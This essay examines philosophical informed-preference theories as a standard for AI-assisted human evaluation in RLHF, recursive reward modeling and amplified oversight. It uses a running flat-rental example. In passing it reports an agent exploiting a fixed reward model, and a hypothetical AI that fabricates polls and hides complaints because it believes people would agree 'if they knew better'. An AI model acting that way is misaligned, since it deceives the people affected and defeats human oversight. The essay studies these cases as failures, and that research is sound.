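# Informed-Preference Theories as a Standard for AI-Assisted Human Judgment

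## Why AI-assisted evaluation appeals to a better-informed user

Informed-preference theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, which may differ from what she wants now. Philosophers developed these theories to explain wellbeing. AI researchers have come to a similar idea through a practical problem. They need people to judge the output of AI systems, much of which is hard to judge. One remedy is to have a second AI system help the person who is judging.

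A user may approve an answer, then withdraw her approval when an AI assistant points out a flaw in it. It is natural to treat the second verdict, her assisted judgment, as the better guide to her intention, meaning what she was trying to get the system to do, whether or not her words captured it. This assumes that if a user's verdict changes once she is better informed, the new verdict is closer to what she intended.

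Suppose Mara asks an AI system for the cheapest flat within 30 minutes of her work. The system finds three. Flat A costs £1,150 a month plus £140 for heating and is 20 minutes away. Flat B costs £1,220 including heating and is 28 minutes away. Flat C costs £1,260 including heating and is 12 minutes away. Mara looks at the rents and approves A. But with heating, A costs £1,290, so it is the most expensive of the three and B is the cheapest.

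Mara is both the user and the evaluator, the person who judges the output. Developers often split those roles between customers and hired raters. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that raters' preferences can then shape how a model treats people quite unlike them. Mara's case avoids that complication, so we need only consider how her verdict before help relates to her verdict after it.

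### How human judgments train a reward model

Developers use judgments like Mara's to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, people compare pairs of responses or rate single ones. The developer then trains a separate reward model to predict these preferences. Finally, the developer trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

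Training takes far too many attempts for people to score each one themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention agents that need weeks to learn a single Atari game. A reward model turns a limited number of human verdicts into as many scores as the training requires. The method also relies on judging a result being easier than producing it, which Leike and colleagues assume is true for many tasks. Mara, for example, can look at three flats and pick one even though she could not search every listing in the city.

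Errors in people's verdicts carry over into the reward model's scores. If many people approve flats on the listed rent, as Mara did, the reward model learns that a low listed rent earns approval, and the developer gets a system that seeks out flats with low rents and high heating bills. Training strongly favours behaviour that exploits such errors. In one Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned higher and higher scores from that model while its true score in the game collapsed.

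RLHF also assumes that each rater has a preference about the response and that the rating task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt both assumptions, arguing that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often form a preference on the spot or answer without having one. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people usually have stable preferences between a clearly better response and a clearly worse one. Mara seems to have a stable preference on her question about price. But she may not have one about how much a short commute is worth to her, and an assistant can hardly bring her closer to a preference she hasn't formed.

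### Outputs that people cannot judge alone

Mara could have caught her mistake by looking at the listing again. Leike and colleagues had in mind tasks where extra care would not be enough. Some output is extremely technical, such as machine code; too complex to survey, such as a corporate network or a folded protein; or made up of more numbers than anyone can take in, such as the internal activations of a neural network. Other outcomes take time to appear, so a person who introduces a new gene into an ecosystem cannot judge the result the same day.

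Since then the difficulty has spread to everyday oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe that oversight still ultimately relies on human judgment, while each generation of models produces longer and more complex output for people to evaluate. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions about factual accuracy, unsafe actions by AI agents, deception and similar issues. Without help, committees of three answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. The figure is weak evidence about human judgment in general, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which both people and models make many mistakes, but it does show that such questions are easy to find.

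*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. A reviewer who could understand any one document may still be unable to read them all.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed handling such tasks with recursive reward modeling, in which trained systems help train the next ones. The first step is ordinary reward modeling, in which the user judges a first agent's work unaided and her feedback trains it. She then trains a second agent on a harder task, and the first agent helps her evaluate the second agent's work. The second agent helps her evaluate a third, and so on. The helping agent may provide relevant background information, summarize a large body of data, interpret the new agent's internals, or solve a smaller problem that the user has delegated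 to it.

Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To reward it properly, the user would have to read each novel in full and judge its quality, which is slow and expensive. So an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, traces how the characters develop, and assesses the flow of the prose. These tasks are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can first train the assistant on her own feedback.

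At every level, the target is an agent that behaves as the user intends, which is how Leike and colleagues define a solution to the alignment problem. They assume that a system can learn those intentions accurately enough from feedback, and they leave aside whose intentions should count and how to weigh one user against another.

A piece of logical notation they borrow from complexity theory makes the structure plain. Write φ for the user's evaluation, which either accepts a piece of behavior or rejects it. Without assistance, the agent has to find some behavior x that she accepts:

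∃x φ(x)

With one assistant in play, the agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, and the user judges x with the help of y:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Each further level of recursion adds another alternating quantifier. Leike and colleagues use the analogy to argue that the scheme could handle very hard problems, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They do not discuss that the notation treats assistance only as more input to φ and fixes the user's standard of judgment from the start. This is reasonable for an assistant that adds £140 to a rent, but less clearly so for one that summarizes a novel, because a reader who gets the plot without the jokes may come to judge the book by its plot.

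Leike and colleagues acknowledge several weak points. The user has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, since the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. She does less of the work herself at each level, and automated systems fill in more of the detail as she comes to trust them. They also did not know whether small errors in one assistant would grow into larger errors in the next agent or whether the training could dampen them. They suggest that if the errors stay bounded, one could argue step by step that the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction.

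### Google DeepMind's better-informed judge

Recursive reward modeling is now one of several methods that use AI to help people judge AI output they could not judge well alone. Google DeepMind calls these methods amplified oversight, and others call them scalable oversight. Some of the methods supply critiques of the output, and others stage a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge, with mixed experimental results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, gives these methods the common aim of producing feedback as good as a human could give if she met two conditions: she grasped every reason behind the system's output, and she could reflect without limit on which decision was correct.

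The standard still applies. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) refer readers to the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall vision.

The second condition is an idealization that nobody meets. It specifies an improvement to a person's knowledge, imagination, reasoning or time to reflect, and the response she would give with that improvement is the one that is supposed to count. Mara can form an informed preference this afternoon, with accurate information and some careful thought. Neither she nor anyone else can form an ideal preference, which would take complete information and unlimited powers of thought. The difference matters because any actual assistant delivers something like an informed preference, while the DeepMind standard requires something close to an ideal one.

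The first condition concerns only the AI system's reasons, which may leave out facts about the options. Suppose the system ranked the flats by listed rent and had no heating data. Mara could understand every reason behind its answer and still not know about the £140, although she might notice that heating was missing and ask. Shah and colleagues accept this limit. Their method is meant for cases where a system's output is bad for reasons present in the system or its training. They class harm that results from the system lacking facts as a mistake, to be handled in other ways. Philosophers who appeal to a fully informed person, however, usually want her to know about the options themselves.

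Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second system, trained to find flaws, picks out a few lines, and a person quickly decides whether they are a flaw given the clients' original intentions. The assumption about informed verdicts is most convincing here because the clients had a purpose before the assistant said anything. The suspect lines either serve that purpose or do not, and someone shown those lines can judge that better than someone faced with the whole contract.

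The company's researchers apply the same reasoning to human bias. People sometimes reward an answer for its length, and Shah and colleagues describe biased judgments of this sort as ones that people would not endorse on deeper reflection. Similarly, the LessWrong post *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values", but that eliciting this information may take reflective thinking instead of snap judgments, and AI assistance to counter their biases. On this view, people remain the authority on their own values, and the assistant helps them express the judgments they would endorse on reflection.

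Experiments have mostly tested whether AI help makes verdicts more accurate, not whether it brings them nearer to what a user intended. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted committees with committees that had one of two kinds of AI help. Overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7% with one and 64.5% with the other. On questions that the AI model had answered wrongly, accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22%, so the assisted raters corrected fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of assistance. All the scores measure agreement with a reference answer. Researchers have good reason to work this way. A speaker in the talk *Scalable Oversight* explained that the team studied fact-checking partly because its ground truth is arguably more objective than that of preference or quality judgments. But a reference answer can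 be used only to check accuracy, and many requests have none.

Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which the appeal to better information goes badly wrong. An AI system plans a new city in which every neighborhood has the same layout, fabricates polls in favor of the plan, and hides the complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the result, yet believes that they would agree "if they knew better". Shah and colleagues classify this as misalignment, and they add that the system knows people would object if they had all the relevant information. So the system takes "knowing better" to mean agreeing with the plan. In amplified oversight, a real person receives the reasons and gives the verdict, whereas this system acts on its own forecast of what an improved version of that person would say.

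### Intentions, informed preferences and other targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, shows that aiming at "what the user wants" can mean at least six different things. The table gives Gabriel's list, with Mara's request as an illustration.

| Target | What the AI system does | What it might mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Takes "cheapest" to mean the lowest listed rent, and picks A |
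| Expressed intentions | What she intends it to do | Counts heating as part of the cost, and picks B |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior shows she prefers | Picks C, if she has always paid extra to live near work |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Picks B, or C if she would then think the shorter journey worth £40 |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Picks C, if less commuting would do her more good than the money |
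| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Rules out any flat that it would be wrong to help her rent |

Gabriel objects to each of the early entries. Following instructions literally can give people what they asked for but did not want, as when King Midas's touch turned his food to gold. Intentions are a better target, but they can be irrational or rest on false information. Behavior is a poor guide because people act from ignorance or addiction, and because deprived people may have learned to want less. Informed preferences remove many of these errors, and Gabriel grants that they may be closer to what a person really wants.

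Informed preferences cannot be observed directly, so a designer has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences people actually show, and someone must decide how that correction works. Informed preferences can also be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume, for whom full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. A man who wants to ruin his neighbor may still want to after learning more about him, and the information may help him do it. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also choose worthwhile ends, so someone who devotes her life to counting blades of grass is not fully rational. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested to rely on, and concludes that a system aligned with informed preferences may still need limits on what it does.

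Amplified oversight aims at the user's intentions (the second row of the table) but relies on informed preferences (the fourth row) to identify them. Leike and colleagues want agents that follow the user's intentions, and the contract reviewer checks for flaws against the original intent. However, the judge whose verdict is supposed to reveal that intent has more information, and has reflected more, than the user had when she made her request. This makes no difference in the heating bill example. Mara wanted to spend as little as possible, and the £140 bears directly on that, so switching from A to B clearly brings her closer to what she wanted.

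The assistant then adds that C would shorten Mara's journey by 16 minutes each way for £40 a month more than B. She thinks it over and takes C. She knows more than she did when she chose B, so by the same assumption C is even closer to what she intended, although she asked for the cheapest flat and C is not the cheapest.

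## How philosophers define informed preferences

Mara had asked for the cheapest flat, but once she knew about the heating bills and journey times, she preferred flat C. It may be the best flat for her even though it is not the cheapest. Philosophers developed informed-preference theories of a person's good by finding cases where earlier definitions were wrong.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, compares preference satisfaction theories with their two main rivals. Mental state theories hold that people are well off to the extent that they have experiences such as pleasure. Objective list theories hold that goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Preference satisfaction theories hold that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. A preference is satisfied when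 the preferred thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything about it. On this view, if Mara wants people to read a novel she published years ago, she is better off when they do, even if nobody tells her.

In the simplest version, S is any person and x is anything she might have or do:

x is good for S if and only if S desires x.

### From actual desire to true preferences

People often desire things that are bad for them. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 describes someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. People also fail to desire things that would be good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. The simple version of the theory implies that pineapple would do him no good.

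One remedy is to ask people who have tried it. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), wanted to know what makes one pleasure better than another, apart from there being more of it. As a schema, Mill's answer is:

x is a better pleasure than y if and only if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer x, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to.

If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. A fool's preference for remaining a fool doesn't count, because he knows only one side of the question. Mill also requires that the judges still be able to enjoy both pleasures. Many people who love poetry when they are young later give it up for easier pleasures, and Mill replies that they had already lost the capacity for poetry. That reply defends the test, but it also gives reason to doubt the competence of anyone who knows both pleasures and prefers the lower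 one.

Mill's test also depends on other people's preferences. Even if nine out of ten people who know both opera and football prefer opera, S may be someone who would prefer football. Sobel therefore restates the root idea so that S's good depends on what she herself would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both options.

Another gap in Mill's account is that his judges compare pleasures apart from their consequences. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), considers a man who wants champagne although he knows it will make him ill. The man has foreseen the illness but has not, in Sidgwick's term, "fore-felt" it, so the prospect does not move him as the illness itself will. Sidgwick therefore asks what a person would desire with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having the desired thing would be like.

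Even that is not enough, since the champagne may taste exactly as he expected. The forecast has to cover what follows from drinking it as well. But we cannot simply say that a choice was good for someone if he foresaw the results and never regretted them, because some choices change what a person is able to want. Sidgwick describes a man who sinks into the life of a "contented pig" and dies without regrets. We think it all the worse for him that he never minded. Sidgwick's final formula deals with this case by fixing the moment of judgment:

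x is good for S on the whole if and only if S would now desire and seek x, if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course of action open to her.

Under this formula, the man decides as he is "now", before he sinks, and because he must consider "every course of action", he compares the pig's life with the better one he could have had. Mara would picture a winter of 28-minute journeys from B and a winter of 12-minute journeys from C, along with what she could do with the extra £40 a month.

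Later writers usually credit Sidgwick with the first explicit full-information theory, the view that a person's good is determined by what she would want if fully informed. Sidgwick himself was more guarded about this view. He called it intelligible and admissible, noting that it defines a person's good wholly in terms of facts, actual or hypothetical. But he thought it closer to common sense to add that reason directs a person to aim at her own good, which this definition leaves out.

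A vivid forecast may still fail to shift a desire that S acquired by habit. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), gives the example of someone who had a bad teacher and years later resents a stranger with the same accent. He knows perfectly well that the stranger is not the teacher. Richard Brandt had proposed a more persistent treatment in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy, a person confronts her desires with relevant information, and does so repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right time. The drinker, for instance, would picture the hangover each time he reached for the bottle. On this approach:

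x is good for S if and only if S would desire x after going through cognitive psychotherapy.

A desire passes Brandt's test if it survives repeated reminders of the relevant facts, whether or not it is a good desire to have. The man's resentment would therefore pass if it persisted after every reminder that the stranger is not his teacher.

Information can also leave S's reasoning untouched. She might know every fact about two mortgages and make a mistake in the arithmetic, or choose between them in a panic. The economist John Harsanyi, in an earlier paper, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), separates a person's manifest preferences, which she shows in her behavior, from her true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are free of all three:

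x is good for S if and only if S would prefer x if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind that best supports a rational choice.

Harsanyi meant these corrections to respect what he calls preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be her own wants. On this view, when we say that S wants something bad for her, we mean that it conflicts with her own deeper preferences. In the 1992 paper, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that will not work. A doctor who prescribes the right one is still serving Ron's wish to get well.

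The principle is harder to apply to a drug addict, who has strong reasons both to stop and to continue. For Harsanyi, the addict's real preference is whatever he decides after reflecting carefully on the facts. If he decides to quit, he really prefers quitting, even if he keeps giving in. A patient in pain may likewise choose to stay on addictive painkillers, while Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

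Harsanyi later also required that the preference be genuine. This excludes compulsive desires, such as the desire to wash one's hands again and again, and tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. The requirement is sensible, but it goes beyond better information and logic, because someone has to decide which of S's preferences are really hers, and facts about her options are not enough to decide this.

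### Why the fully informed person became an advisor

Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi all imagine an improved version of S and ask what she would want. If we call this improved version S+, their theories have a common form:

x is good for S if and only if S+ would desire x.

Suppose Mara wants to go to the cinema this evening and does not know when the films start. Looking up the times would be good for her. But Mara+ already knows the times, so she has no desire to look them up. The schema therefore implies that looking them up would do Mara no good. This example comes from the same LessWrong post, and the problem arises whenever a person needs to find something out.

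Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. Robert Shope identified it in 1978 in definitions from many areas of philosophy. The schema explains what is good for S through a conditional: if S were fully informed, she would desire x. When x is a piece of research, a fully informed S would not desire it, although it is still good for the actual S. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) quotes Robert Johnson's more general 1999 account, which describes the fallacy as overlooking ways in which the two halves of the conditional depend on each other or on the thing to be defined. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) applies the fallacy to reasons for action. An ignorant person may have a good reason to go to the library, but full information would remove that reason.

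Becoming fully informed can also change a person's tastes. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, borrows an example from James Griffin in which S+, the fully informed version of S, has developed a refined palate by tasting many wines and wants an expensive bottle. To S it tastes exactly like the cheap one, so it is no better for her. Sobel's other example is a food with such a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. S has a reason to try it, but S+ no longer does because she has already tasted it. Sobel calls S's reason fragile because becoming informed destroys it. He suspects that fragile reasons are common, given how much a person would have to change to become fully informed.

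Peter Railton's solution, published in 1986, was to ask S+ for advice. S+ is fully and vividly informed about S and her circumstances, makes no cognitive errors, and never fails to choose effective means to her ends. She considers S's actual situation:

x is good for S if and only if S+ would want S to want x.

Mara+, the fully informed version of Mara, has no use for the film times, but she would want Mara to want to look them up. Mara+ may love the expensive wine and still want Mara to save her money. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Theories of this form are known as ideal advisor theories, a name Sobel takes from Connie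 Rosati.

The definitions differ in what they improve about the person, and some omit conditions that others require. A dash means the definition sets no separate condition.

| Theory | Whose response counts | Facts | Vividness | Logic | State of mind | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual desire | S as she is | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mill | Most people who know both pleasures | Acquaintance with both | Firsthand experience | — | Able to enjoy both, and not moved by duty | — |
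| Sidgwick | S with perfect foresight | All consequences of every option | Feels as well as knows what each would be like | — | — | Judges now, with the whole future in view |
| Brandt | S after cognitive psychotherapy | Relevant information | As vivid as possible | — | — | Repeated, at the right moments |
| Harsanyi | S with her errors corrected | All relevant facts | — | Greatest possible care | The one that best supports rational choice | — |
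| Railton | S+, advising S | Everything about S and her circumstances | Fully vivid | No cognitive error, and effective means to her ends | — | Considers S's present situation |

Railton improves the question by asking what S+, the fully informed version of S, would want for S, but he doesn't settle how she should answer. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) compares her to a man who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. He wants this for his own sake, so his wish is no evidence of what is good for the neighbor. S+ has different goals from S, so her wishes for S might be no better a guide. If she wanted leisure for herself and a life of hard work for S, we would conclude that she had a perverse wish to see S suffer.

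Requiring S+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent toward S means wanting what is good for her, and "good for S" is the phrase being defined. Shemmer proposes instead that S+ must be able to justify her advice, at least to someone whom S has reason to trust. For example, S+ might undergo a religious conversion that her information permits but does not require. She might then want S to convert too, but she could not show S why converting would be reasonable. Shemmer thinks the justification requirement gives the most coherent reading of Railton, but argues that the resulting view still conflicts with ordinary ideas about wellbeing.

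Sobel notices a smaller problem with the wording. S+ might want S to want to win races, but only because the training would keep S healthy. Winning races would then not be what is good for S. He suggests asking instead what kind of life S+ would want S to have.

Zhuang questions how anyone could work out what S+ would advise. Suppose David is alone in a foreign city and turns on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. If we use his present tastes to infer whether a fully informed David would want him to go, we miss the possibility that he has never cared for music but would love it once he heard it. We could instead use the tastes he would have if fully informed, but the actual David might sit through the festival feeling nothing. If we admit that only the informed David could know, Zhuang argues, we have explained David's good by a personal desire that we cannot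 explain. Railton could answer that there is a fact about what David would want even if no observer can discover it. That may save the definition, but it offers little help to an assistant deciding whether to mention the festival.

### An evaluator who knows too much

An evaluator can commit the conditional fallacy too. Suppose a developer wants Mara to compare two answers to her request for the cheapest flat. One answer only names flat B, while the other also explains that A has the lowest rent but costs £1,290 with heating. Before she rates them, an AI assistant tells her about the heating bills so that she can judge accurately.

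Mara now knows that both answers are correct. She learns nothing new from the explanation, so she treats it as padding and rates that answer lower. If many evaluators do the same, their ratings train the reward model to favor the bare answer. The next user, who has had no briefing, sees that A has the lower rent, assumes that the system made a mistake, and rents the more expensive flat. The assistant improved Mara's judgment about which flat was cheaper but worsened her judgment about which answer was more useful, because the explanation was valuable to someone who did not already know its contents.

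Raters sometimes reward an answer just for being long, so a developer might welcome Mara's verdict as a correction. To judge whether it is one, the developer needs to know whether the extra text would have helped the person who asked.

The developer can apply Railton's solution by asking Mara which answer she would want to receive if she had not yet heard about the heating, rather than which one she prefers now. To answer, she has to set aside what she has just learned, which may be difficult. Alternatively, the developer can have informed evaluators check whether the answer is correct and uninformed ones try to act on it.

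The order of events also matters, as a dispute about a more literal kind of advisor shows. Kate Manne holds that a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal advisor who actually talks it through with her would leave her somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun applies this to a thirsty man who thinks his glass contains gin when it contains petrol. The man has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but once the advisor has told him, he has no motive left to inquire. Manne replies that we can consider a shorter conversation, in which the advisor says only that the glass does not hold what he thinks and asks whether he would like to know more. At that point he does want to find out.

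A developer could copy this by telling Mara that the listed rents leave something out, and asking which answer she would rather read before revealing what is missing. Hyun accepts that stopping early works for the man with the petrol, but describes a case where it fails. An extremely introverted woman is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend. Even the briefest conversation exhausts her, so by the time the advisor has spoken to her, she no longer wants company. Her case is odd, but a real assistant can also change the situation it is meant to help with. For example, a user who wants to solve a puzzle herself can no longer do so if the assistant begins by explaining the solution.

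### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli divides preference theories by how much they demand of the person. They differ over which preferences make someone better off when satisfied:

- Actual preference theories count the preferences that S happens to have when she chooses.
- Informed preference theories count the preferences that S is able to form from accurate information and considered judgment about her options and circumstances.
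- Ideal preference theories count the preferences that S would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

Informed and ideal theories both set conditions on what a person knows and on how consistent her preferences are. A typical consistency condition is transitivity, which means that if she prefers C to B and B to A, she should prefer C to A. Ideal theories require her to meet all such conditions in full. Informed theories let her fall short, and how much she needs to know can depend on who she is and what she is choosing. Mara should know the rents, heating bills and journey times before she picks a flat, but she need not know the age of the boiler in every building.

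These labels do not always match what earlier writers called their theories. In 1992 Harsanyi used "informed preferences" for what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. This standard is much the same as his 1982 definition, which Fumagalli treats as an ideal theory. Sidgwick's perfect forecast and Railton's S+ also belong with the ideal theories. Mill's view is closer to the informed theories because his judges are actual people who have tried both pleasures.

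Fumagalli argues that the standard criticisms weaken actual-preference and ideal-preference theories but not informed-preference theories. Actual preferences are often inconsistent or mistaken, and they can depend on the wording of the options. People who have adapted to bad circumstances may even prefer what harms them. Ideal preferences avoid these faults, but the idealized self who forms them is very different from the actual person. The economist Tyler Cowen objects that a version of him with a radically different brain would be a different individual and could not judge his welfare. Other critics argue that nobody can specify "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" without making value judgments. Informed preferences are less vulnerable to these objections, because the person who forms them can be recognizably the same person with a few false beliefs corrected. Fumagalli also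 defends them against economists who doubt that anyone can reconstruct them.

Informed theories are also less vulnerable to the conditional fallacy. Mara can correctly believe that she does not know the film times, and prefer to look them up for that reason. Robertson similarly suggests that advisors may need only to recognize that a person is ignorant, and can sometimes share her ignorance. The problem returns if we tell Mara the times and then ask whether she wants to look them up.

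The more modest standard requires someone to decide when S knows enough. Mara prefers B when she knows the rents and heating bills, but prefers C when she also knows the journey times, and both preferences rest on accurate information. Fumagalli can reasonably say that choosing a home requires information about the journey, but that is a judgment about which facts matter to Mara, and whoever selects the facts for her will often make that judgment.

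Google DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight most resembles an ideal preference theory, since it sets no limit on how well the judge can reflect. But she only has to understand the AI system's reasons, so she may know less than Harsanyi's chooser. Shah and colleagues start from the principle that people would know everything the system knew and always correctly endorse its outputs, then make this aim more modest by limiting it to one input and one output at a time. This gives the judge less to review, but she is still an ideal judge of what she does review.

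If Fumagalli is right, DeepMind has chosen one of the weaker types of theory to imitate, but its researchers are not trying to define anyone's good. On LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out what someone values only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. An ideal judge could therefore be a useful target even if she would give strange answers about peculiar foods and expensive wine. The more practical worry is that nobody can give the ideal judge's verdict, so nobody can measure how far a real user's verdict falls short of it.

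### A person's good and what she asked for

All these definitions cover only some of what people want. Sidgwick considers only what a person desires for his own sake and as an end rather than a means. Mill excludes preferences that come from a sense of moral obligation. These limits make sense in a theory of wellbeing, since people want many things that do them no good, such as the success of a charity they will never hear from again.

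Requests have no such limits. Mara might be looking for a flat for her brother or following her employer's instructions, in which case the request would not be about her own good. She can also ask for something she knows is bad for her. Sidgwick's drinker would not want the champagne if he could feel tomorrow's illness in advance, so on Sidgwick's formula it is not good for him on the whole. But if he orders a glass, the waiter knows what he means, and a waiter who brings water has either misunderstood the order or overruled it.

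## Whether information gives a preference more authority

Sidgwick, Harsanyi and Railton all give weight to what a person would want with better information, even when it conflicts with what she wants now. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that this view needs a defense, even if it seems obvious when someone wants to drink from a glass without knowing it holds bleach. He also argued that most philosophers who define a person's good by her desires cannot provide that defense. A developer who trusts Mara's assisted judgment over her first one faces the same challenge.

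### Why we improve a watch

A response can either track a right answer that exists independently of it or constitute the right answer, in which case the answer is right because it was the response given. For example, an opinion poll tracks how a town will vote, while the votes themselves constitute the result. If the poll is unreliable, the pollster has good reason to take a larger sample. But if the voters are badly informed, officials do not change the ballots to show how people would have voted had they known more.

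Mara's verdict about which flat is cheapest tracks the answer, because B costs the least whatever she thinks. Subjectivists about wellbeing believe that a person's good is different. In their view, as Sobel explains it, her desires do not merely track what is good for her but make it good for her. Enoch's argument against subjectivists who appeal to improved desires runs as follows:

1. We normally improve a procedure to make it a more reliable guide to something independent of it. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time does not depend on the watch.
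2. If the watch's reading made it the time, this reason would disappear. Whatever the watch showed would be right, even with a dying battery.
3. Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things good for her, much as the reading in step 2 would make it the time.
4. So they cannot justify improving her desires by saying that the improved ones are more reliable.
5. No other justification is both adequate and consistent with subjectivism.
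6. So subjectivists who appeal to improved desires are either making an ad hoc repair or tacitly assuming a good that does not depend on desire.

Most of the dispute is about step 5, which Enoch defends by examining the other justifications in the literature. The simplest justification is that improved desires give the right verdicts in cases such as bleach and pineapple. Philosophers call a theory extensionally adequate if its verdicts are right in every case. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that these theories meet that standard, but he points out that many different theories could give the same verdicts, so a good theory needs something else in its favor. A bare list of all the correct verdicts would also be extensionally adequate but would explain nothing.

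David Lewis appealed to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more when they know the options well. Enoch replies that people assume, perhaps without realizing it, that some things are good whatever anyone desires. On that assumption, imagining an option fully is a way to find out whether it is good. So the best explanation of the practice is that people treat informed desires as evidence of what is good independently of desire, even if they are wrong to believe that anything is.

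A subjectivist could agree that people are wrong about this and propose that we keep trusting informed desires but drop the belief in independent value. Enoch concedes that his argument does not apply to such revisionary theories, although they may face other problems. Sobel notes that this weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in a revisionary spirit.

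A developer could similarly propose to treat Mara's assisted verdict as the one that counts, and defend the policy by its results. But the developer would then have to give up the claim that assistance reveals a preference she had all along.

### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the most obvious reason to inform people, which is to show them what their options would be like. To find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best, we might ask her to clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and change the order in case she can still taste her toothpaste when she tries the first. We could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it toward the answer they want. These steps improve her response, but we need not assume that she has a favorite flavor independently of how she responds.

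The test does help her get some independent facts right, namely how each flavor tastes to her. In Enoch's terms, her impression of a flavor is like the watch, and we have the usual reason to make it accurate. The preference she forms from that impression can still constitute the answer.

Sobel also has to explain why the informed preference should count for more. Subjectivists start from the idea that whether something benefits a person depends on whether she wants it, so they need to distinguish wanting a thing from only seeming to want it. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage "as it is falsely imagined to be". If she would lose the desire on learning what the marriage would be like, then in one sense she never wanted the marriage she would actually have.

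Sobel accepts that in the ordinary sense she wants to marry him, but argues that what she pictures does not match what she would get. People often recognize such a mismatch in their own lives, as when someone gives up a new hobby after a week and says they never really wanted to do it.

The best philosophical case for saying that an informed user shows what she really wants is that information can correct a mistake about her options without replacing her preference with a wiser one. When Mara approved flat A, she pictured paying only the listed rent, but none of the three flats was that cheap. When the assistant tells her about the heating, it only has to show her that A is not the flat she had in mind.

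Sobel mentions another possible justification, in the spirit of Hume. Desires cannot be true or false, but reason can discover facts, so someone who forms her desires in light of all the facts is as rational as she can be. Giving more authority to the desires of a more rational person is not ad hoc. But Sobel doubts that this is what most subjectivists had in mind, because they required less than full information. Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. Sobel's own rationale also requires only the facts that bear on what an option would be like.

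Enoch also argues that subjectivists should count actual desires unless they have a special reason not to. Railton was attracted to subjectivism because he thought a person's good must engage her and not feel alien to her. Enoch takes "her" to mean the person as she actually is, not a better-informed version of her. He suspects that subjectivists turn to informed desires only because relying on actual ones leads to bad verdicts.

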